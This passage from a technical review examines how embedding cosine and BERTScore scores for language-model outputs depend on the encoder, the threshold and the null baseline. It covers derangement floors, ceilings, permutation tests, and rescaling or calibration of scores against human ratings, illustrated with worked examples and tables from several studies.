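Pairs with a cosine above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on training examples, were counted as having the same meaning. Among the most frequent tenth of the examples, only 25 percent were above the threshold, whereas humans had labeled 54 percent as having the same meaning.

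A second dataset, with human ratings from 1 to 10, showed the same tendency for pairs of different words. Adding frequency to a linear model that predicts the ratings from cosines raised the share of variation explained only from 44.3 to 44.6 percent, so a simple correction for frequency is not enough.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a geometric cause. They collected ten uses of each of 39,621 words and measured the smallest sphere that encloses each word's ten vectors. Frequent words had larger spheres, with a correlation of 0.62 between radius and log frequency. If a word's vectors cover a wider region, fewer of them will lie close to any given vector. But their formal argument covers only two dimensions and does not explain why frequent words are less similar to themselves across contexts.

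BERTScore is built from such cosines, so an answer in common words could score lower than one in rarer words even if both match the reference equally well in meaning. Zhou and colleagues raise this concern for BERTScore and similar metrics, but they tested words rather than whole answers, so the size of the effect on an evaluation is unknown. The effect would not be a constant offset, because two answers to the same question can contain words of very different frequency.

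### Fixed thresholds

Even an offset that is the same for every score can change which texts pass a fixed threshold. *bge base en* defends high floors but still advises anyone who needs a threshold to choose it from the scores on their own data, and gives 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 as examples.

The right threshold can differ greatly between encoders of similar design. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) describes a system that searches for reusable code. With BGE-small, a cosine of 0.71 already indicated a strong match. With E5-small, most pairs of distinct functions scored near 0.85, and an equally strong match needed about 0.92. A threshold of 0.71 would accept nearly every pair with E5-small, and one of 0.92 would reject many good matches with BGE-small.

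Tacheny found that, with a similarity threshold of 0.8, human raters had also scored 73.4 percent of the accepted sentence pairs at 0.8 or above for all-mpnet-base-v2, but only 29.0 percent for gte-base. By this standard, more than two thirds of the pairs accepted with gte-base were errors, even though gte-base ranks pairs slightly better than all-mpnet-base-v2.

Thresholds can also change which language model wins. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) tests whether models can find an idiom in another language with the same meaning as a given one. It counts an answer as correct if its cosine with the reference idiom reaches a threshold, and reports results for two thresholds. When the models also received a definition of the original idiom, two of them changed places:

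| Model | Correct at 0.70 | Correct at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 52.2 percent | 25.7 percent |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 51.1 percent | 27.1 percent |

The differences are small and may not be meaningful, but a constant offset can reverse a ranking of models by pass rate even though it leaves the order of the individual answers unchanged. If a different encoder scored every answer exactly 0.1 higher, a threshold of 0.80 would accept the answers that 0.70 accepts now, and Claude would move ahead of Gemini.

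### Comparisons across encoders

Scores from different encoders are not comparable, even if you subtract the average difference. *G-IdiomAlign* tested this directly on 18,785 pairs of idiom definitions. The average cosine was 0.67 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.78 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a difference of 0.11. But the difference was 0.01 or less for a tenth of the pairs and at least 0.21 for another tenth. For one pair, the Qwen score was 0.45 lower.

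The two encoders mostly agreed on the order, with a rank correlation of 0.784, but a correlation of that size still allows many reversals. Tacheny counted reversals among six encoders by taking every combination of two sentence pairs and checking which pair each encoder scored higher. Two encoders disagreed on 8.0 to 14.8 percent of the combinations, depending on which encoders were compared. Applying an increasing function to an encoder's scores can't remove these disagreements, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

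*Why are similarity scores lower with text-embedding-3-small?* shows both problems in a small case. The developer of a tutoring chatbot compared three student questions with an exercise on the prime factors of 15. With text-embedding-ada-002, the questions scored between 0.77 and 0.79, and one about statistical software came last. With text-embedding-3-small, they scored between 0.20 and 0.25, and the software question came first. The developer had to lower the threshold from 0.7 to about 0.2. All three questions have little to do with the exercise, so their order may be mostly noise, but all three passed the old threshold and two pass the new one.

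### Rankings from crowded encoders

Most evaluations that use whole-text cosines rely on encoders with contrastive training. For these, Parupudi's results suggest that replacing cosine with another simple metric is rarely worthwhile. Anisotropy is more likely to change which text scores higher when the vectors come directly from a language model without further training. The top coordinate's share of variance is easy to compute on a sample of the evaluation's own texts. The 0.01 threshold is only a rough guide, but a share of several percent is a good reason to distrust the order of the scores.

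Evaluators most often use such models through BERTScore. RoBERTa-base, a smaller relative of BERTScore's default English encoder, is one of Parupudi's crowded encoders, and one coordinate holds 8.4 percent of its variance. Parupudi averaged each text's token vectors, while BERTScore matches tokens one by one, so the loss may differ. There is also evidence of a problem at the token level, since Timkey and van Schijndel found that correcting for the dominant dimensions made cosines agree better with human judgments of word similarity.

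How much anisotropy affects a ranking depends on how close the models are in quality. In the SemScore study, BERTScore ranked twelve language models of very different quality in nearly the same order as human raters did. If two models are similar, a slight bias in the scores toward certain punctuation or rarer words could decide which ranks higher.

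## How should a null baseline be built?

Random words, a stock phrase and a good answer to the wrong question are all uninformative, but their similarity scores can differ widely. The choice of null baseline therefore depends on which explanation of a high score the evaluator wants to rule out.

### Candidate baselines

| Null baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Empty string | What does a crash or a missing answer score? |
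| Random words | What does the encoder give to any text at all? |
| The answer's own words in random order | How much of the score comes from vocabulary alone? |
| One constant generic answer | What would a system score if it ignored every input? |
| A copy of the prompt | How much of the score comes from repeating the question's names and terms? |
| A blanket refusal | What would a system score if it never attempted the task? |
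| The model's own answers with the wrong references | How much of the score is specific to the item? |

The empty string and random words mainly test the encoder and the software, because even a poor system usually writes fluent text about something. Shuffled answers and copies of the prompt contain information about the item, so they are not strictly null outputs, but they are useful for showing what a system could score from the right words alone. A blanket refusal is correct when the reference is also a refusal, so its floor should be computed from the other items.

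A constant answer can be surprisingly hard to beat. Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026), in *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, compared systems that write reports on chest X-rays with baselines that never see an image. One baseline always gives the same report of a normal chest, and another gives a random report from the training data. The metric is RadCliQ, which combines BERTScore with other measures and is better when lower. The table shows the two baselines and four of the systems on two test sets:

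| | MIMIC-CXR | OpenI |
|---|---|---|
| Constant normal report | 1.52 | 0.77 |
| Random training report | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| CheXagent-2 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| RaDialog | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| CheXOne | 0.98 | 0.67 |

All four systems beat both baselines on MIMIC-CXR. On OpenI, all four still beat the random report, but only CheXOne beats the constant one. At least five of the ten published systems in the comparison score below the constant report there, probably because far more OpenI patients have normal X-rays, so "normal" is usually close to the truth.

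LLaVA-Rad may interpret OpenI images with some success, since it scored higher than the random report, but a system that ignored the images would have scored higher still. An evaluator who used only the random report as a floor would miss this. Embedding similarity can produce the same gap between the two kinds of baseline, because a constant text whose embedding lies close to the shared direction scores higher on average than random pairs do.

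The constant answer should also be a realistic alternative to the system. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) used a template for a normal scan, which a radiologist would otherwise start from and edit. It used a language model to count clinically significant errors instead of comparing embeddings. Most of the 13 CT systems had more of these errors than the template, because they added more unsupported findings than correct ones. Several chest X-ray systems had fewer errors than the template.

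### Pairing answers with the wrong references

The last baseline in the list of candidates needs no new text. It reuses the model's answers and changes only which reference each one is compared with. A reshuffling that leaves no answer with its own reference is called a derangement, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the model's answers to all the test items and keep them fixed.
2. Shuffle the references with a recorded random seed. If any answer still has its own reference, shuffle again. About 37 percent of random shuffles succeed, so this rarely takes more than a few attempts.
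3. Check that the new references really are wrong. If two items ask the same question or have nearly identical references, don't pair them with each other.
4. Score each answer against its new reference, using the same encoder and settings as in the real evaluation.
5. Average the scores to get the floor, and repeat with other seeds to see how much it varies.

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) used a derangement to evaluate five language models on questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They compared each model's answer with every human reply to the question, a median of 14 replies. For BERTScore they kept the highest score, and for cosine similarity they took the average. The floor has to be calculated the same way. With 14 replies, an unrelated answer has 14 chances of a lucky match, so a floor measured against a single reply would be too low for a best-of-14 score.

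A derangement uses every answer and every reference exactly once, so the real and mismatched comparisons have the same lengths, vocabulary, tone and number of refusals. If a model's answers score high only because they are long or in a certain style, they will score equally high against the wrong references, and the gain over the floor will be zero.

If a system always answers "the the", shuffling its answers doesn't change the average BERTScore, so its gain over the shuffled baseline is 0 however high that average is.

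An answer's length may still match that of its own reference better than that of a random one, because some questions invite long replies from people and models alike. Krishnappa and colleagues tested how well word counts predicted the gain on individual questions. In the median case, word counts explained only about 3 percent of the variation in that gain.

### The floor as an average

Suppose a model has answered three questions, and the cosines between its answers and the references are these invented values:

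| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Answer 2 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Answer 3 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The real score is the average of the diagonal, 0.75. Three items have only two derangements, with averages of 0.583 and 0.597. Together they cover each of the six off-diagonal cells once, and those cells average 0.59, so the gain over the null baseline is 0.16.

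In general, each wrong pairing is equally likely in a random derangement, so the expected floor is the average of all the cells off the diagonal. For whole-text cosines we can calculate it without any shuffling. Let **ā** be the average of the *n* answer vectors, **r̄** the average of the *n* reference vectors (all scaled to length 1 beforehand), and *s* the real score. Then

$$\text{floor}=\frac{n\,\bar{\mathbf{a}}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{r}}-s}{n-1}\approx\bar{\mathbf{a}}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{r}}\quad\text{for large } n.$$

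The floor thus depends on the average direction of the model's answers and on that of the references. Two models can have different floors on the same test with the same encoder, and a floor measured by pairing human references with each other may be wrong for both.

If all the questions share a subject, so do the wrong references, and comparing against the derangement removes the part of the score that answers earn just for being on that subject. This comparison is right for judging whether an answer fits its particular question. Testing whether answers are on the subject at all requires references from other subjects.

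### Recovered variable names

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) gives an example of a baseline that hid a real effect. Programmers give variables names such as "count" or "total", but compiled programs often no longer contain them. A decompiler, which reconstructs readable code from a compiled program, then has to use placeholders such as "param_1". Asjad asked Claude Sonnet 5 to replace the placeholders with descriptive names, then used the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to measure the cosine similarity between each new name and the original.

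The test had 25 textbook functions, which the model had plausibly seen in training, and 20 new functions. Asjad wrote the new ones after fixing the analysis plan and kept them unpublished, so the model could not have memorized them. The average cosines were:

| Comparison | Textbook functions | New functions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's names with the correct originals | 0.367 | 0.309 |
| Original names with unrelated original names | 0.306 | 0.311 |
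| Model's names with originals from other functions | 0.257 | 0.237 |
| Placeholders with the correct originals | 0.239 | 0.222 |
| Placeholders with originals from other functions | 0.229 | 0.212 |
| Original names with accepted synonyms | 0.428 | 0.435 |

Asjad's first baseline paired original names with unrelated original names, but the evaluation compares a name written by the model with one written by a programmer. These differ in style. Where the programmer wrote "total", for example, the model wrote "running_sum". The model's names were less similar to original names in general, whether or not they were correct. On the new functions the baseline scored 0.311, so the model's 0.309 looked like chance, and a released draft of the study reported it that way.

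The corrected baseline scores the model's names against the original names of other functions. This baseline is 0.237, and the model's gain over it is 0.072. On the textbook functions, the gain rises from 0.061 with the first baseline to 0.110 with the corrected one. The correction required no new output from the model.

Placeholder names like "param_1" scored 0.222 on the new functions, far below the supposed chance level of 0.311. Such names can hardly be worse than random, and a score well below chance is a good reason to suspect the baseline. Against their own floor of 0.212, the placeholders show almost no gain, as one would expect.

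Asjad preregistered the analysis plan and later reran part of the experiment, but neither step could reveal the mistake because both kept the wrong comparison. Outside readers found the mistake in a late draft.

A second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, received the same decompiled code and scored 0.328 on the new functions. Its own floor was 0.223, so it gained 0.105. With Sonnet's floor, its gain would have been 0.091. The two models differ by 0.019 in raw score and by 0.033 in gain, so using each model's own floor widens the difference here. Asjad still declines to rank them, because each model ran with only one prompt, which wasn't tuned to it.

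### Adding a ceiling

A gain of 0.072 is hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. A ceiling is the score of an output that people would accept as good. Together with the floor, it gives the share of the available range that a system covers:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Asjad's ceiling comes from synonyms that a reviewer would accept, such as "counter" for "count", written down before looking at any model's output. On the new functions they scored 0.435 on average, so Sonnet's share is

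$$\frac{0.309-0.237}{0.435-0.237}=\frac{0.072}{0.198}\approx 0.36.$$

The corresponding shares are 0.64 for Sonnet on the textbook functions and 0.50 for Gemini on the new ones. Each share is a position on a scale from mismatched names to good synonyms, not a percentage of correct names.

Asjad gives two caveats about this ceiling. First, only 47 percent of the names in the new functions had a handwritten synonym, compared with all of the names in the textbook functions, so 0.435 is less reliable than 0.428. Second, the synonyms are short, like the original names, while the model tends to use compound names. "running_sum" may be a good name for "total" and still be too different in style to score at the ceiling. If so, the ceiling is too high for this model, and the true share is larger than 0.36. The same mismatch of style spoiled the first baseline.

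The choice of ceiling has a large effect. If the ceiling were 1, the score for identical names, Sonnet's share on the new functions would be only 0.09. That standard is harsh because it penalizes every synonym. With the synonym ceiling, a model that reproduced the original names exactly would have a share far above 1.

For longer answers, the natural ceiling is how well one person's answer matches another's. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, recommend such human ceilings for evaluations of language models in general. They had 37 models fill in questionnaires as particular Lithuanian employees, and scored how closely each set of answers resembled the data from 263 real employees. Their ceiling was 0.825 when they set aside a fifth of the employees and scored them against the rest, but 0.886 when they scored 100 employees against all 263. Part of this difference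 may come from sample size, but the 100 employees are also among the 263, so they are partly compared with themselves.

Baselines can have the same flaw. A purely statistical imitation of the questionnaire data scored 0.936 when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted it to all 263 employees, and 0.824 when they fitted it only to people outside the group it had to imitate. The best language model scored 0.814. A floor or ceiling should not draw on the references used for scoring unless the real system can too.

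### Permutation tests

A small gain may be luck, especially with few test items. A permutation test asks how often a random pairing of answers and references would do as well as the real one. The evaluator shuffles the references *K* times, computes the average score each time, and counts the number *k* of shuffles that reach or exceed the real score. The p-value is then

$$p=\frac{k+1}{K+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the real pairing as one of the possible pairings, so p can never be 0. If none of 500 shuffles reaches the real score, p is 1/501, or about 0.002.

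The shuffles for this test should strictly be ordinary ones, which can leave an answer with its own reference, because the real pairing is then one of the possible outcomes. The difference is small in a large test set, since an ordinary shuffle leaves only one answer with its own reference on average.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend permutation tests for cosine-style similarity metrics, including embedding similarity, and consider 500 shuffles typically enough. Their own example is a cosine called Tucker's congruence. It compares which questions go together in a model's answers with which go together in people's answers, and 1 indicates the same structure. They shuffled the labels of the questions to see what congruence arises by chance:

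| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 |

Work engagement has the higher raw value but is the weaker evidence. All 30 models with a usable result on work performance beat chance, while 10 of the 37 on work engagement did not, including one with a congruence of 0.856.

Chance values are high in this example partly because the calculation searches for the best alignment between two sets of numbers before comparing them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė base their recommendation on that search. The cosine between two whole-text embeddings involves no search, so their argument doesn't apply directly, but the recommendation still holds because chance values can be high for other reasons. The argument applies better to BERTScore, which searches for the best match for every token.

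The p-value does not measure the size of the gain. With thousands of items, even a trivial gain is statistically significant. Krishnappa and colleagues therefore report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. When they used cosine similarity, d was about 2 between real and mismatched answers.

A permutation test also doesn't measure how much the gain would change with other test items. For Sonnet's names on the new functions, 95 percent of Asjad's shuffled averages lay between 0.223 and 0.253. The real score of 0.309 is clearly outside this interval, so chance pairing is an unlikely explanation, but the interval doesn't describe the uncertainty of the 0.072 gain. An evaluator can estimate that uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set from the existing items with replacement and recalculates the result. Seibold and colleagues resampled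 patients in this way and used the same draws for both systems when comparing two.

Neither method accounts for variation between runs of a language model. When Asjad reran the experiment on the new functions with identical inputs, the main conclusions held, but the smallest effect that one comparison could reliably detect rose from 0.039 to 0.056.

### Scores in standard deviations

A z-score expresses how far a result lies above the floor, using the spread of the null scores as the unit. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, used z-scores to evaluate text decoded from brain scans of people listening to or reading stories. Their system combines a language model, which proposes possible next words, with the brain data, which determine which of the resulting word sequences to keep. For the baseline, they ran the same system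 but replaced the brain-based selection with random numbers. They produced 200 random texts for each test text and computed

$$z=\frac{\text{score}-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the random texts' scores. One of the scores was the cosine between embeddings from the encoder BGE-M3. If a decoded text had a cosine of 0.62 with its reference, and the random texts averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the z-score would be 3.

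This baseline is much closer to the real system than random words would be, because the random texts come from the same language model, have the same length and draw on candidate words proposed in the same way. The z-scores also put the metrics on a common scale, so Guo and colleagues could show word overlap, word error rate and embedding similarity side by side.

But a z-score doesn't measure quality either. If the random texts' scores varied half as much, the same gain of 0.12 would give a z-score of 6. And because averages vary less than single scores, the z-score for a test set's average grows with the number of items even if the gain stays the same.

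Random selection doesn't rule out the possibility that the brain-based selection might favour generic text that resembles most passages of a story. Such text could score higher than the random texts without containing anything about the particular passage. Comparing each decoded text with the wrong passages would reveal this. Guo and colleagues compared decoded and reference texts from different points in the story, and they report that the decoded content corresponded to the reference at matching times.

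### A check with unrelated questions

Some evaluators measure only a few unrelated pairs. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, GPT-5.2 and human experts answered nine standard questions about each of 723 reports of suspected side effects and explained their reasoning. The researchers worried that anisotropy might inflate the cosines between explanations, but found that explanations for unrelated questions, such as questions 2 and 10, scored about 0.30 to 0.40. From this they concluded that the embeddings were nearly isotropic and did not need whitening, a transformation that evens out the variance in all directions.

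The check shows that, with this encoder, texts of this kind can score well below the average of 0.563 for matching explanations, so the scale is not compressed into a narrow band near 1. It doesn't show that the vectors are nearly isotropic, since a floor of 0.35 within one collection would imply an average vector of length 0.59 instead of 0. That floor may come from the shared topic rather than the encoder, because all the explanations concern drugs and side effects, and Parupudi's random texts averaged only 0.051 with the closely related paraphrase-mpnet.

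The average cosine also does not show whether variance is concentrated in a few directions. In the same study, a single direction accounted for 91.8 percent of the variance in a projection of the embeddings. The researchers attribute this to the experts' explanations, which were nearly identical from case to case for most of the questions. For questions 2 to 4 and 6 to 9, only 0.3 to 1.5 percent of the texts were unique, mostly because the reports lacked the information needed for a specific explanation.

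This repetition matters more for the evaluation than the isotropy does. Much of the gap between 0.563 and 0.35 may arise because both texts answer the same question, rather than because GPT-5.2's explanations agree with the experts'. A derangement within each question would compare GPT-5.2's explanation for one patient with the expert's explanation for another. Where the experts wrote almost the same sentence for every patient, the mismatched score would nearly equal the real one, and the cosine would contain almost no information about individual cases.

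Question 5, on other possible causes, is more promising. In the cases where the expert had identified such a cause, about 92 percent of the expert texts were unique, so a derangement of those texts could show whether the model's reasoning fits the particular patient.

### Related but wrong

Scoring above a derangement baseline shows that answers are more similar to their own references than to other references. A wrong answer about the right subject can easily do that. For example, with all-mpnet-base-v2, the negated programming descriptions of Nikiema and colleagues score 0.88, compared with 0.83 for versions with synonyms and 0.03 for unrelated descriptions. If we take the unrelated descriptions as the floor and the versions with synonyms as the ceiling, the negated versions have a rescaled score of (0.88 − 0.03)/(0.83 − 0.03), or 1.06, which is above the ceiling.

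*BackTrend* (2026) found the same problem with predictions of research trends. For each real trend in research on large language models, it lists the prediction by GPT-5.4 that BERTScore rated most similar. A language model acting as judge rejected all but one of these predictions as different research directions, yet the rejected ones scored between 0.867 and 0.912, about the same as the one it accepted. In two cases, a rejected prediction had a higher BERTScore than one the judge accepted. *BackTrend* attributes this to shared technical vocabulary and similar phrasing.

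A stricter baseline can test for such errors. The evaluator can replace the random wrong reference with the reference of the most similar other item, or with a copy of the correct reference that has one decisive fact changed. If the real answers don't clearly beat that baseline, the metric can't distinguish correct answers from near misses on this test. In their brain-decoding study, Zhang and colleagues note that embedding scores may drop too little when a negation is flipped or content is missing. They also report word and character error rates, and treat the embedding scores only as rough signs of plausibility.

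A gain over the floor also does not show where the information came from. Asjad tested this by giving each occurrence of a placeholder a randomly chosen replacement, so that a reader could no longer follow a variable from one line to the next, and running the models again. If Sonnet had relied on those connections to name variables, its scores should have fallen. On the new functions, they changed by about 0.001 (95 percent interval −0.030 to +0.034).

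Sonnet's names were therefore related to the original ones, but Asjad's experiment found no measurable evidence that it had produced them by tracing the variables through the code. Sonnet may have relied on general naming habits, or on the arithmetic and loops that the damage left intact. The experiment does not show which of these it used.

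## What do rescaling and calibration correct?

Rescaling and calibration correct the scale of a similarity score, so that a reader can tell how far it lies above a baseline or which human rating it corresponds to. Rescaling applies a linear function that moves a chosen baseline to zero. Calibration fits an increasing function, usually a curved one, that turns raw scores into estimates of human similarity ratings. Neither changes which of two pairs of texts scores higher, but a curved function, unlike a linear one, can change which language model has the higher average.

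### BERTScore's baseline

Zhang and colleagues, the developers of BERTScore, rescale a raw score *x* with the formula

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-b}{1-b}$$

where *b* is the baseline. To estimate it, they paired sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, at random and averaged the BERTScores of a million such pairs. The paired sentences share almost no words, and BLEU gives them a score of around zero. Each combination of language and encoder has its own *b*, and the same procedure applies to precision, recall and F1.

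*b* is an average, so many random pairs fall below it and get negative scores, even though Zhang and colleagues call it an empirical lower bound.

Rescaling multiplies every difference between scores by 1/(1 − *b*), which is about 6 when *b* is 0.83. This makes a small difference easier to see but no more reliable, because random variation grows by the same factor. Correlations with human ratings and Cohen's d stay the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer rescaling only to make the scores more readable.

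Rescaling changes the percentage differences between models, which can mislead readers. In the study of Reddit questions by Krishnappa and colleagues, the best and worst of five language models had raw F1 scores of 86.59 and 85.34 out of 100, a difference of 1.5 percent. After rescaling, the same answers scored 26.62 and 19.78, which makes the best model appear 35 percent better.

The baseline also depends on which layer of the encoder supplies the token vectors. The value of about 0.83 for roberta-large belongs to layer 17, according to PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the software's download page. Krishnappa and colleagues used layer 12 of the same encoder, and their figures imply

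$$b=\frac{0.8659-0.2662}{1-0.2662}\approx 0.817.$$

With the layer-17 baseline, the best model would have scored 0.21 instead of 0.27. With each result, the software prints a code that records the encoder, the layer and the software versions, and its PyPI page advises researchers to publish this code.

### Mismatched answers after rescaling

If *b* were the right floor for the Reddit study, answers paired with the wrong questions would have a rescaled score of about 0. They scored 13.83. The last column of the table uses the study's own floor instead, the average raw score of the mismatched answers:

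| F1, out of 100 | Raw | Rescaled with *b* = 81.7 | Rescaled with the study's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's answers | 86.59 | 26.62 | 14.9 |
| Mismatched answers, average of five models | 84.25 | 13.83 | 0 |

More than half of the published 26.62 is thus a score that answers to other questions would also get.

The software's baseline is too low here for two possible reasons. It comes from web sentences, while the study compares short answers with Reddit replies. It also comes from single pairs, while the study keeps each answer's best score among all the replies to a question. In their appendix, Krishnappa and colleagues also give results averaged over the replies, which makes it possible to separate the two. With this scoring, the five models' mismatched answers have rescaled averages between −0.015 and 0.026, so the web baseline suits Reddit text quite well, and taking the best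 match accounts for nearly all of the 13.83.

An effect of this size is plausible because the median number of replies is 14, and the highest of 14 independent values from a normal distribution is on average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean.

A reader who has only the rescaled scores can still apply the study's floor, because rescaling twice has the same effect as rescaling once with the higher baseline. With the published values, (26.62 − 13.83)/(100 − 13.83) gives 14.8 percent, which differs from the table's 14.9 only because of rounding.

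This floor is an average over models. After rescaling, mismatched answers still score about 0.12 for three of the models, 0.16 for another and 0.18 for the best one, so no single *b* can bring all five to zero. Rescaling the best model with its own floor lowers its score to between 0.10 and 0.11. But using a separate floor for each model applies a different linear change to each one, which can alter their ranking.

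A baseline *b* near 1 also makes the rescaled score sensitive to small errors. For the best model here, raising *b* by 0.01 lowers the rescaled score by about 0.04.

### Three calibration curves

Rescaling fixes the meaning of two points, the baseline and a perfect match, but it doesn't establish which human rating corresponds to a score halfway between them. Tacheny estimated this by fitting curves to 5,749 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark and testing them on 1,379 others. People had rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5, and these ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

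Each of the six encoders needs its own calibration curve. For pairs with a raw cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was 0.699 to 0.763 with all-mpnet-base-v2, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2, 0.633 with bge-base, and only 0.189 to 0.209 with e5-base and gte-base.

Tacheny tried three increasing functions, choosing each one's parameters to minimize the squared difference between its output and the human ratings. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

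$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha s+\beta)}}$$

Here *s* is the raw cosine. The slope α determines how much the curve stretches the encoder's narrow range, and the curve passes through 0.5 at *s* = −β/α. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the calibrated score can't exceed *g*(1), which is below 1. No sigmoid score reached 0.9 on the test pairs, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject every test pair, including near-identical sentences.

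Beta calibration adds a third parameter, so that the curve can rise at different rates near the top and the bottom:

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\gamma+\alpha\ln u-\beta\ln(1-u))}},\qquad u=\frac{s+1}{2},\qquad \alpha,\beta>0$$

As the cosine approaches 1, the term −β ln(1 − *u*) grows without limit and the calibrated score approaches 1.

Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases, without assuming a formula. Suppose four pairs have cosines of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 and human ratings of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The rating drops from the second pair to the third, so the method replaces both ratings with their average, giving 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. This merging creates ties but never reverses the order of two pairs. Because each step is estimated from the ratings near it, isotonic regression needs more rated pairs than the other two methods.

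### Six encoders on one scale

To measure how well scores match ratings, Tacheny used the expected calibration error. This sorts the test pairs into ten bins by score, takes the difference between the average score and the average human rating in each bin, and averages the differences, giving larger bins more weight. Precision at 0.8 is the share of pairs scoring 0.8 or more that people had also rated at least 0.8. The calibrated columns give the range over the three curves:

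| Encoder | Error, raw | Error, calibrated | Precision at 0.8, raw | Precision at 0.8, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.087 | 0.014–0.018 | 67.2% | 78.9–83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.084 | 0.024–0.026 | 63.9% | 84.9–85.0% |
| all-mpnet | 0.042 | 0.038–0.039 | 73.4% | 78.9–80.6% |
| bge-base | 0.220 | 0.022–0.025 | 52.3% | 83.1–84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.354 | 0.013–0.017 | 29.6% | 83.1–85.9% |
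| gte-base | 0.359 | 0.021–0.022 | 29.0% | 78.9–82.8% |

Calibration helps most with the encoders whose raw scores are most inflated. It hardly changes the scores from all-mpnet, whose raw cosines were already close to the human scale. The choice of calibration curve matters little except near the top of the score range. After calibration, precision at a given threshold is nearly the same for every encoder, so a developer could switch encoders without changing the threshold.

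The improvement in precision comes entirely from a stricter threshold. For e5-base, a calibrated score of 0.8 corresponds to a raw cosine above 0.8, and using that cosine as the threshold would accept the same pairs. A stricter threshold may also reject more pairs that are similar, which precision doesn't measure.

Calibration also reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair, from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078. The gap can't disappear, because calibration doesn't remove differences in how the encoders rank pairs.

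*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports a similar limit in calibrating the 1-to-5 ratings that language models give as judges. Fourteen of seventeen methods improved on the raw ratings by a statistically significant amount. But the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration, even though some of the methods need not preserve order.

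A low calibration error is weak evidence that a metric is good. A function that gave every pair the average human rating would have a calibration error of zero on similar data, yet it couldn't distinguish a paraphrase from an unrelated sentence. Least-squares fitting pulls a poor metric's scores toward that average. In a linear fit, the standard deviation of the calibrated scores equals that of the human ratings multiplied by the correlation between metric and ratings. With a correlation of 0.3, the calibrated scores have 30% of the spread of the ratings.

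Subasic and colleagues favor quantile matching, which avoids this compression by replacing each score with the human rating at the same percentile. For example, the top tenth of the raw scores gets the ratings of the top tenth of human judgments. This reproduces the distribution of the ratings well, but it would do so even for a metric that assigned scores at random. A report on a calibrated metric should therefore include its rank correlation with human ratings.

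### Ratings collected in another way

Tacheny also applied the curves, without refitting, to two datasets with different instructions for the raters. In SICK-R, people rated how related two sentences are, on a scale from 1 to 5. In STR-2022, they repeatedly picked the most and the least related of four pairs, and their choices determined each pair's score. The calibration errors, with the sigmoid as an example, were:

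| Encoder | SICK-R, raw | SICK-R, calibrated | STR-2022, raw | STR-2022, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.056 | 0.086 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| all-MiniLM | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.046 | 0.137 |
| all-mpnet | 0.041 | 0.111 | 0.046 | 0.140 |
| bge-base | 0.117 | 0.096 | 0.159 | 0.115 |
| e5-base | 0.252 | 0.099 | 0.340 | 0.140 |
| gte-base | 0.262 | 0.072 | 0.357 | 0.083 |

For the first three encoders, calibrated scores matched human ratings less closely than uncorrected scores did. The calibrated scores of all six encoders were now too low. Tacheny considers the rating instructions the most plausible cause, but the sentences changed too, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the instructions. The discrepancy was largest in the middle of the scale and nearly vanished around 0.8. That would make sense if two sentences can be closely related without being similar in meaning,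 while near-paraphrases are both.

The encoders still remained comparable with one another. The average gap between two encoders fell from 0.169 to at most 0.078 on SICK-R, and from 0.232 to at most 0.085 on STR-2022. A borrowed calibration curve can therefore help when researchers switch encoders, even if its values no longer match people's ratings.

Language model evaluations usually involve a much greater change of material than this. The STS Benchmark consists almost entirely of single sentences, and its raters judged similarity rather than correctness. To put scores on a human scale, an evaluator needs people to rate answers like those in the evaluation, using the standard that matters there.

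### When model averages change places

A linear map with a positive slope keeps the order of model averages as well as the order of pairs, because the average of the rescaled scores is simply the rescaled average. This is not true of a curve. Take two models with two responses each, and the sigmoid with α = 20 and β = −17, which rises steeply around 0.85 as a curve for an encoder with inflated scores might:

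| | Raw scores | Raw average | Calibrated scores | Calibrated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05, 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Model B | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.27, 0.35 | 0.31 |

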